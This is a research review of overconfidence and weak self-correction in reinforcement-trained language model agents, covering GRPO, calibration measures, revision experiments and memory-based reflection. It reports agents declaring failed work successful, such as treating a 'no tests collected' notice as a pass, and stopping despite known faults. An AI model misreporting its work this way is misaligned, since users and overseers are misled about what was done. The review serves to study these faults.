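# Overconfidence and weak self-correction in language model agents after reinforcement training

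## How agents are trained by reinforcement, and what counts as checking and correcting

A language model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It runs a command or edits a file, reads the result, and chooses its next action, until it judges the work done. Developers now train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Often the reward depends only on the final result. Agents trained this way have become very capable, but they also skip checks, overlook evidence against their plans, and report success on work that has failed. It is hard to determine whether the training causes these faults or only fails to remove them.

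Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a function that rounds prices wrongly. The agent opens the file, changes the wrong line and runs the project's tests, but it mistypes the name of the test file. The test program prints that it collected no tests. The agent sees no failure in this output, takes it for a pass and tells the user that the fix works.

An observation is whatever the computer returns after an action, in this case the notice about missing tests. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with the agent's reasoning, actions and observations in order. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, write it as τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, a_{T−1}, o_T), where each a is an action and each o an observation. The scaffold is an ordinary program that runs around the model, supplying the prompt and tools, carrying out each command and passing the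 result back. A scaffold that printed a prominent warning whenever no tests ran might have prevented the mistake with the price function.

Real trajectories contain the same mistake. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,794 trajectories from seven models in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. In one trajectory, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's directory. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository.

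### What the training rewards

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is correct. Typically an automatic checker, such as a hidden set of tests, gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. This number alone is of little use for training, because a correct result is more informative on a hard problem than on an easy one. The training method therefore compares each reward with a baseline. PPO, an older method, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which instead uses the average reward of several attempts at the same problem and needs far less computing power to produce the baseline.

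One round of GRPO runs as follows. The model makes a group of G attempts at one problem, and the checker gives each attempt i a reward Rᵢ. The trainer then computes the advantage of each attempt:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in attempt i receives this same advantage. The trainer makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Other terms in the formula limit how much the model changes.

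Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the price function and one succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so μ is 0.25 and σ is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.43, about −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero, so the training's push toward the success equals its combined push away from the three failures.

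If all four attempts fail, the mean is 0 and every reward equals it, so all four advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The standard deviation is also 0, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The same happens if all four succeed. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved that for right-or-wrong rewards, the training step on a problem is σ times the contrast between the average successful and the average failed attempt, where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G for k successes in G attempts. The model therefore learns most when the attempts split evenly. If it solves a problem with probability p, a group is unanimous, meaning all its attempts succeed or all fail, with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Using 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of groups of eight are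 unanimous.

For this reason, a model can fail to learn a useful habit. If careful checking would let the model solve a hard problem, but it checks carefully only once in a thousand attempts, most groups will contain no attempt that succeeded through checking to compare with the others.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it can reinforce bad habits and discourage good ones. Suppose that in its one successful attempt at the price function, the agent found the right line by luck and ran no tests, while in a failed attempt it tested its fix, found that it didn't work and said so. GRPO then makes skipping tests more likely along with the lucky edit, and makes the admission less likely along with the bad edit. If the failed attempt had instead ended in a false claim of success, that claim would have received the same negative advantage, so the reward favours neither the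 admission nor the false claim. Zhu (2026), in *Closing the Reflection Gap*, therefore goes a little too far in arguing that training on outcomes alone teaches agents to suppress honest reports of error. Checks made before the end of an attempt can change its result. Where they do, they appear more often in successful attempts, and outcome reward should favour them. The formula therefore gives an agent some incentive to check its work and none to report honestly, though what training does in practice can't be determined from the formula alone.

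### Confidence, and telling success from failure

An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual rate of success. For example, a calibrated agent completes 80% of the tasks on which it gives itself an 80% chance. An agent is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its success rate, and researchers often report overconfidence as the mean stated confidence minus the share of successes. Discrimination is the separate ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures.

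Three measures are in common use. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the estimates into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the estimate and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better for both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Estimates that rank every success above every failure score 1, and random estimates score 0.5 on average.

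Consider ten tasks of which an agent completes three, and three ways in which it might have rated its chances.

| Estimates | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 76% on every task | +0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the three successes, 70% on the seven failures | +0.46 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 1 |

The agent in the first row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't distinguish the attempts that worked from those that failed. The agent in the last row is badly overconfident, but rechecking the work it rated at 70% would find every failure. The first agent still has the better Brier score, even though that score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate successes from failures.

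The difference matters because miscalibration is easy to repair from outside the model. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2-Codex to judge code changes written by the same model. They then fitted a curve that converted its stated confidence into corrected probabilities, which reduced the ECE to 0.01. But such a curve doesn't change the order of the estimates, so it could not improve the AUROC, which was 0.58 with a confidence interval that included chance.

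Most agents don't state their confidence as a number. They only declare a task complete or not, but we can still check these declarations against results. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models current in November 2026 on long chains of programming work, in which each step builds on the agent's own earlier code. When an agent reported a step complete and named no shortcoming, the step failed the hidden tests 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Steps declared successful were therefore only slightly less likely to fail than steps overall, though the difference varied by model. The two rates were 26% and 43% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 82% and 86% for Grok 4.7.

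### Where correction can fail

Self-correction means changing one's own wrong answer, belief or plan to a better one. In an agent, it usually begins with self-verification, in which the agent checks its own work, for example by running tests or inspecting the files. Luo and colleagues count an action as a check only if it obtains outside evidence about whether the solution meets the task's requirements, so an agent's statement that its work is correct does not count.

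In one example where every step succeeds, the model GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language whose compiler verifies proofs. It wrote a full proof and sought evidence by running the compiler. It took in the error message, concluded that its base case was wrong, and rewrote that part instead of finishing. It then compiled the proof again, this time successfully. Seeking evidence, taking it in, revising the belief, changing the action and repairing the work are separate steps, and agents fail at each of them.

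An agent can run checks and still fail to seek evidence. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout engine that passed every public test but got floating elements wrong. The public tests contained 2 cases of the relevant kind, and the hidden tests contained 22. Tests that an agent writes itself won't catch errors caused by misreading the specification if the tests rely on the same misreading. An agent may also check only its latest work. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents extend software features in stages, without telling them which stages had failed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

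The agent with the price function obtained evidence but misread it. An agent can also read the evidence correctly and explain it away. In Zeng and colleagues' trials, one agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation required 0. It accepted this result because the code inherited from the previous release returned the same value, and it stopped with more than three hours left.

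An agent can recognize a problem without correcting it. In 26% of failed steps in the same trials, the agent listed specific failing tests or missing features in its final report and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes unused. Such an agent shows little or no overconfidence, because its belief is accurate and its report is honest, but it has not corrected the problems it found. Other agents keep working but repair the wrong thing. Zhao and colleagues found that this was the main activity in 24% of failed trajectories once recovery had become impossible, for a median of 21 further steps.

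An agent makes a confirmation-style error when it keeps a belief or plan because it did not seek, take in, or act on the evidence against it. This covers every failure above except the last kind, in which an agent accepts that its work is broken but lacks the skill to fix it. If that agent clings to a wrong diagnosis during the repair, it makes a new confirmation-style error. Most of these errors may come from not seeking evidence. When Zhao and colleagues classified the decisive error in each of 1,184 failed trajectories, 30.7% were false premises, assumptions that the agent never verified, while only 4.4% were misread outputs and 4.1% were cases of carrying on against contrary evidence. They also found that 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal, while 37% of failed runs did so before the point of no return. This gap probably overstates how much more responsive the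 successful runs were, because they had their whole length to respond, while the failed runs had a median of one step between the decisive error and the point of no return.

The term comes from confirmation bias in people, the tendency to search for, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes. In a classic 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told 29 participants that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and had them propose other triples to discover it. The rule was "increasing order". *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants whose first announced rule was right had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, while the ratio was 0.24 for those whose first rule was wrong. When eleven language models played the same game, their ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and models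 with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

The parallel with human confirmation bias has limits. A test that fits one's guess can still refute it. Someone who believes the rule is "increasing order" when it is really "goes up by twos" will discover the mistake by trying 1-5-9. Preferring such tests is therefore not a bias in itself, although it works poorly when the hidden rule is broader than the guess, as Wason's was. In people, the bias is also stronger when they want a conclusion to be true or see it as part of their identity. The term "confirmation-style" describes what an agent does with evidence, without assuming any such motive.

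### The problem of cause

If a trained agent regularly treats missing tests as passing tests, the fault may come from pre-training, in which the model learned to predict vast quantities of human text. It may also come from the next stage, in which developers train the model to imitate examples of good work. If those examples contain few failed checks, the model has had little practice with them. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the fault or left it unchanged. The fault may also be in the scaffold rather than the model.

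The scaffold may account for much of an agent's behavior. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of the tasks in one scaffold and 40% in another. With Claude Sonnet 4, the share of failures due to misuse of information the agent already had ranged from 57% to 80% depending on the scaffold. Each model's training was the same across scaffolds. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports similar systematic shifts across 143,209 trajectories. But the scaffold is not always the cause. Luo and colleagues found that their agents almost always checked a finished solution, although the scaffold's basic prompt did not tell them to.

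Comparing one model with another does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because the models can differ in other ways. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes two agents facing the same one-line bug. The agent running Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the bug, fixed it and verified the fix, while the agent running GPT-4 created a file, searched and edited. Those models differ in size, data and every stage of training. Switching a model's extended reasoning on and off also fails to isolate reinforcement learning, because the model has already been through all its training in both settings. In Qwen3-32B, the switch moved the model's ratio in Wason's game from 0.50 to 0.14.

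Measuring one model immediately before and after reinforcement learning, on the same tasks and in the same scaffold, separates the causes, but few studies do this. Even then, it may be unclear how much evidence should have been enough to change the agent's answer. For this reason, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch in a puzzle world where the right answer is known. In that world, the number of groups expected to contain a success predicts what the models will learn from training.

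Before-and-after comparisons can also make a model look less overconfident when it has mainly become better at the task. Zhu had a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, write database queries, look at the results and mark its own final answer right or wrong. Training with a version of GRPO cut the share of wrong answers among those the model had marked right from 32.8% to 24.0%. But the share of wrong answers overall fell further, from 42.8% to 27.5%. Before training, an answer the model had marked right was about 10 percentage points less likely to be wrong than its average answer. After training, the difference was only 3.5 points, so the model's approval had become a weaker sign that an answer was right, even though the model was much better at the task.

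## Asking a model to correct its own answer

To correct itself, an agent has to judge its own work and use the results the computer returns. In 2023 and 2024, researchers studied self-judgment alone by asking models to reconsider their answers to written questions without tools or other outside feedback, which is called intrinsic self-correction. The models are long out of date, but the experiments established when revision helps and when it does harm.

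In the usual procedure, the model answers a question, critiques its answer, and then answers again with the critique in its context. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 was asked how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly answered $75. When told to review its answer and find problems, it reasoned that a pack of four lasts two days, which makes $2.50 a day, but then multiplied this by 15 instead of 30 and changed its answer to $37.50.

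Researchers at first had high hopes for self-correction. *Self-Refine* (2023) used separate prompts to have one model write a draft, give feedback on it and revise it, repeating the last two steps until the output met a stopping condition. The method needed no additional training, and its examples include making a dull chat reply more engaging and a program faster. *Reflexion* (2023) applied the idea to agents. After each attempt, the agent turned the signal from its environment, which could be just pass or fail, into a written lesson that it read before trying again. Over 12 rounds, this raised success by 22 percentage points on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated world. It also improved results by 20% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, and by up to 11% on short Python programming tasks.

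### Revision with and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues noticed that several of these successes had relied on access to the correct answers. In the HotpotQA experiment, for instance, a program compared each answer with the answer key and ended the revision as soon as the model was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. They therefore ran the procedure both with and without the key.

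The experiments used 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 1,221 everyday questions with five options each from CommonSenseQA, and 100 questions from HotpotQA. GPT-3.5 answered all of them, while GPT-4 answered a random 200 from each of the two larger sets. Each model could revise each answer up to twice. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and dataset | First answer | Revised, with key | Revised, without key |
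|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain in the third column becomes a loss in the fourth. The gains are also less impressive than they look, because random guessing can produce similar ones. On a question with five options, a program that guesses among the untried options each time it is told its answer is wrong will fix a quarter of its original errors on the first retry and another quarter on the second. This would have raised GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% the model reached. GPT-4, which tended to keep its first answers, gained less than random guessing would have.

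When asked to review its answers without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often turned a right one into a wrong one than the reverse, for a net loss of about 16 problems. On CommonSenseQA the net loss was about 415 questions, so it must have changed at least that many right answers to wrong ones, nearly half of the right answers it started with. Huang and colleagues think the wrong options in that dataset are plausible enough that a model just told to find fault with its answer may switch to one of them.

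GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B both lost accuracy on GSM8K when a prompt told them their answer might be correct or incorrect. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%, and GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90.0%. When another prompt asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, it ended 0.5 percentage points below its starting score on each of two datasets. None of the prompts improved accuracy.

Two further comparisons explain other early successes. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for one round, producing six responses in all, scored 83.2% on GSM8K, but a majority vote among six separate answers scored 85.3%. The benefit of debate may come from having several answers to choose from. In one task from *Self-Refine*, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. Revision raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%, but the first prompt didn't clearly require all the words, while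 the feedback prompt asked which were missing. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, the first draft used 82% of the words, and revision lowered this to 75%.

The effect of a revision depends on three numbers. Let A be the starting accuracy, s the share of right answers that revision spoils, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The new accuracy is

A′ = A(1 − s) + (1 − A)f

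If a model starts with accuracy A, then fixes a fraction f of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction s of its right ones, its accuracy rises only if (1 − A)f is greater than As. The higher the initial accuracy, the larger f must be relative to s. When half the answers are right, f only has to exceed s. At GPT-3.5's 75.8% on CommonSenseQA, f must be more than three times s, and at GPT-4's 95.5% on GSM8K, more than 21 times. GPT-4 had 191 right answers and 9 wrong ones on GSM8K, so even if it had fixed all nine, spoiling ten right answers would have lowered its accuracy.

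### Finding an error and fixing it

A model can fail to correct its answer because it doesn't recognize the error or because it can't fix it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) studied these two problems separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by the model PaLM 2 for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap. For four of the five kinds, human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, with almost perfect agreement. Five models then had to identify the first wrong step or report that there were no errors.

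GPT-4, the best model, succeeded 53% of the time. More deliberation did not reliably help. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step before judging it, its accuracy on the swapped objects rose from 65% to 91%, but on logical deduction it fell from 68% to 10%. Tyen and colleagues found that accuracy on flawless solutions fell as the methods grew more elaborate. They suspect that each extra judgment gives the model another chance to flag a sound step as wrong.

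To test repair, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the location of its first error. The model rewrote that step until it produced something different, then continued from there. On the swapped objects task, this fixed 44% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7% of the right ones, some of which had contained a faulty step. Restarting from a randomly chosen step fixed 20% of the wrong answers, so a fair part of the gain came from trying again, but knowing the location more than doubled the share fixed. As in the arithmetic above, the net effect depends on the model's starting accuracy. Tyen and colleagues calculate that the same repair would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

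They estimate that for most of the puzzles, repair does more good than harm once the error-finder is right 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 was right only 53% of the time. A small model they trained to find errors beat PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles but also fell short of the required accuracy. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) later reported that models had trouble locating errors in students' work even when given the reference solution.

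### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that Huang and colleagues had tested the models unfairly. They objected first that the prompt "Find problems with your answer" implies that there are problems, so a compliant model will invent some. Their second objection was that Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero it always picks the likeliest. Random choices during the review can change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

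The paper's own prompt asked the model to check whether the response "provides the most appropriate answer", and then to answer the question again. With this prompt and zero temperature, four models improved by an average of 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points over six datasets.

At zero temperature, GPT-3.5 initially answered 927 CommonSenseQA questions correctly and 294 incorrectly.

| Prompt for GPT-3.5 | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy after revision |
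|---|---|---|---|
| "Find problems" | 149 | 32 | 66.3% |
| Neutral | 11 | 12 | 76.0% |

The neutral prompt prevented nearly all the damage, but it also cut the number of errors fixed from 32 to 12, for a net gain of one question in 1,221. GPT-3.5 left its answers alone more often with this prompt, but there is no sign that it became better at finding its errors.

Some of the larger gains may have causes other than self-correction. GPT-4-Turbo rose from 81.0% to 84.5% on 200 CommonSenseQA questions at zero temperature. But at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2, its first answers already scored between 84.5% and 86.5%, and revision changed the score by at most half a point. The gain at zero probably reflects an unlucky first round, since this model's answers vary even at that setting. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K, but its first answers scored almost 11 points below those of the much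 smaller 3B version, which suggests that something other than arithmetic lowered its first score. GPT-3.5's rise from 31% to 47% on HotpotQA, with the source passages supplied, is the hardest to explain away, but it was measured on only 100 questions.

The objection about temperature is weaker than the one about wording. Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature and found that accuracy fell. In Liu and colleagues' own trials on CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 lost 7.6 points with the "find problems" prompt at zero temperature and 8.8 at a temperature of 1. Neutral wording isn't always better, either. On GSM8K, the "find problems" prompt led to 17 corrected answers and 9 spoiled ones, a net gain of 8, while the neutral prompt led to 4 corrected answers and none spoiled.

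The reply therefore shows that the collapse Huang and colleagues reported on CommonSenseQA was largely caused by the prompt, and is weak evidence of how well the model could judge its answers. Their main finding still holds, because with a fair prompt most models end up with roughly the accuracy they started with, after three calls instead of one. In Huang and colleagues' trials, a vote among three answers raised the accuracy of an earlier version of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%, whereas three calls of self-correction with a neutral prompt raised a later version's accuracy by 0.3 points.

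The wording also affected some models far more than others. On CommonSenseQA, the wording "find problems" lowered the scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1 by about 10 to 13 points each, but slightly raised Mistral 7B's. Liu and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may be easier to sway because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The comparison can't confirm this, because the models differ in many other ways. Models were also weak at finding errors before outcome rewards were widely used to train reasoning models, so outcome rewards can't be the only cause.

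### Many rounds of revision

If one revision helps a little, perhaps many would help a lot. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what to expect. They assume that s and f stay the same from round to round. Applying the earlier formula repeatedly then gives the accuracy after t rounds:

Aₜ = U − αᵗ(U − A₀), where U = f / (s + f) and α = 1 − s − f

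U is the accuracy at which a round of revision corrects as many answers as it spoils. Each round multiplies the distance to U by α, so accuracy approaches U from wherever it starts. If accuracy starts above U, revision lowers it.

GPT-3.5's self-correction on CommonSenseQA depends heavily on the prompt. With "find problems", the model changed 149 of 927 correct answers to wrong ones (s = 16.1%) and corrected 32 of 294 wrong answers (f = 10.9%). At those rates, repeated revision would move accuracy from 75.9% toward a limit, U, of about 40%. With the neutral prompt, s is 1.2%, f is 4.1%, and U is about 77.5%. Repeated neutral revision would therefore add at most about 1.6 points, and the first half of that gain would take about thirteen rounds.

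The formula also shows why an answer key helps so much. With the key, the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, so s is 0 and U is 100%. Accuracy then becomes 1 − (1 − f)ᵗ(1 − A₀), which can only rise. For example, GPT-3.5's rise from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K is consistent with the model fixing about 19% of its remaining errors in each of two rounds.

Yang and colleagues compared their predictions with five rounds of revision, using eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination, and the curves matched well. When they artificially set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, it converged to the same level each time. On GSM8K, asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered that level below its starting accuracy, and its score fell each round.

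Constant rates are only an approximation, because a model fixes its easy errors first and the hard ones remain. The theory also assumes that the model sees only its latest answer in each round. An agent usually has its whole trajectory in context, including the reasoning that led to the error, so it may well become less likely to fix a mistake as the trajectory grows.

### Errors planted in the reasoning

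A model may also catch an error while it is still working, without being asked to review its answer. To test this, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. A separate model then introduced an error, for instance by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division, and the original model continued the altered text as if it were its own.

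In one problem, a worker's overtime pay was 1.2 times her normal rate, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with 1.5, then wrote that the problem stated 1.2 and corrected the result. Accuracy on GSM8K shows that such recoveries were common in large models and rare in small ones.

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own solution | Error in another model's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
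| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| R1 (671B) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

R1 and QwQ, reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, recovered best from errors in their own solutions. This counts against the idea that such training generally makes models blind to their mistakes. Silver and colleagues think it strengthens an ability that large models already have, since Llama and Qwen recovered from over 40% of the planted errors although neither is sold as a reasoning model. But they did not test any model before and after reinforcement learning, and R1 is more than nine times the size of the next largest model. QwQ's results suggest that the training can make this ability depend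 on a particular style. When QwQ had to continue another model's solution, it often failed to start its usual self-questioning and did worse than either of the two ordinary large models.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Many contradict the problem statement, which the model can still see, and they are not mistakes the model was inclined to make. A model that has misread a problem can misread it the same way when rereading it.

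### Giving way to criticism

GPT-3.5 abandoned its answer about the yogurts because a prompt implied that the answer was wrong. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a Google DeepMind study by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), measured both this tendency and its opposite, clinging to an answer. The researchers asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, showed them advice from another model along with that model's accuracy, and then asked for a final choice. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no opinion. They could also hide a model's first answer from it, which is impossible with people because they remember what they said.

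Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the adviser gave no opinion, yet its confidence rose well above what the evidence justified, by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, without any new information. In a separate test on odd and even numbers, the experimenters replaced the model's right answers with wrong ones, and it rejected these about three-quarters of the time, so it was not simply copying.

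Criticism had the opposite effect. When the adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, the model switched in 85% of trials. Suppose it is 90% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

When an adviser disagrees with a model, the model should switch answers only if its confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy. Yet with an adviser who was right 70% of the time, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence exceeded 0.96. Even with an adviser who was right half the time, that threshold was 0.77. On average, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreement moved it by nearly the right amount.

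These two tendencies may explain much of the dispute over prompts. When asked neutrally to review its own answer, the model tends to keep it. An instruction to find problems has the same effect as a critic's objection, and the model changes its answer although it has no new evidence. An agent can always see its earlier actions, so the first tendency is probably the usual one in agents, at least until a user or another agent objects.

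The larger Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed both tendencies. The reasoning model o1-preview also favored visible answers, but the experimenters couldn't measure how it weighted criticism because they had no access to its token probabilities. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models specifically to revise their answers, which changes what asking a model to revise can achieve.

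### Reflections stored as lessons

A mistaken critique of one answer does limited harm, but an agent that saves its conclusions can repeat the mistake. In *Reflexion*, the agent rereads its saved conclusions on its next attempt at the same task, and in later memory systems it also reuses them on other tasks. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call it a "self-confirmation trap" when an agent makes an error, endorses it on reflection, and stores it as advice. Suppose an airline forbids customers to pay for booking changes with travel certificates. An agent tries to pay for a change this way, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it performed the steps in the wrong order and saves a note to reorder them and retry. If it had instead saved an accurate note that the payment failed, that would not be a trap.

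On tasks from a retail customer-service benchmark where at least one attempt had failed, human annotators classed 22% of the stored lessons as traps when a single agent reflected on its own attempt. The rate was 16% for ReasoningBank, a more structured method of reflection, and 11% for a version that compares four attempts by the same model.

Their remedy, Execute-Distill-Verify, divides the work among three models. Two each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work. The third compares the four trajectories and proposes one to three lessons. The first two then vote separately on each lesson, and only those that both approve enter the memory. This lowered the share of traps to 5%. Among a fixed set of proposed lessons, the double vote rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, but also 18% of the correct ones.

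Agents do worse when their memory returns a misleading lesson. Zhu and colleagues selected cases where this happened and ran the agent 60 times with the lesson, 60 times without it, and 60 times with a corrected version.

| Stored lesson | Same error repeated | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The same model attempted the tasks in all three conditions, so the differences come from the memory, not from training. The error occurred in 30% of runs even without the lesson, which means the trap strengthened a tendency the model already had.

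An agent with no memory completed 76.4% of new tasks in three service domains. Lessons from one agent's reflection on its own single attempts raised this only to 76.5%, while Execute-Distill-Verify reached 85.1%. Most of the improvement seems to come from having a different model compare several attempts. In the retail domain, where the agent repeated tasks it had already learned from, single-agent reflection scored 82.9%, while Execute-Distill-Verify scored 87.1% without its vote and 88.6% with it. Building the memory for Execute-Distill-Verify used 1.85 times as many tokens as single-agent reflection. The reviewers judge each lesson from the existing trajectories without running the task again, so a mistake that the models share can still pass the vote.

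## Reflection in reasoning models trained by reinforcement

Prompting a model to revise its answer rarely helps, but training might. Many developers now use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before their final answer. These models often reflect after reaching an answer, writing something like "wait, let me check" and going over the problem again. Two influential results from 2024 and early 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had taught models to correct themselves this way. Later experiments found that this reflection seldom changes the first answer, and that the training mainly improves the first answer itself.

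### Rewarding a better second answer

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems, told it that each solution might contain an error, and asked it to answer again. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%.

The first attempt used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the second answer. Both answers improved, but the gain from the first to the second didn't, because the model soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, it could earn the same reward by correcting a wrong answer or by getting the answer right at once and repeating it. Training the model to imitate its own successful corrections also failed, because it learned to fix the errors in the examples but not the different errors it made after training.

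Their solution, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards correct second answers and penalizes any drift in the first answers, so that the model gets used to giving two different answers. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement:

b = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. The bonus is α when the second answer corrects a wrong first answer, −α when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 when both answers are right or both are wrong.

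Kumar and colleagues tested the method on 500 mathematics problems. They also tested it with Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The last two columns give percentages of all problems.

| Training and task | First answer right | Second answer right | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, mathematics | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SCoRe, mathematics | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
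| None, programming | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| SCoRe, programming | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

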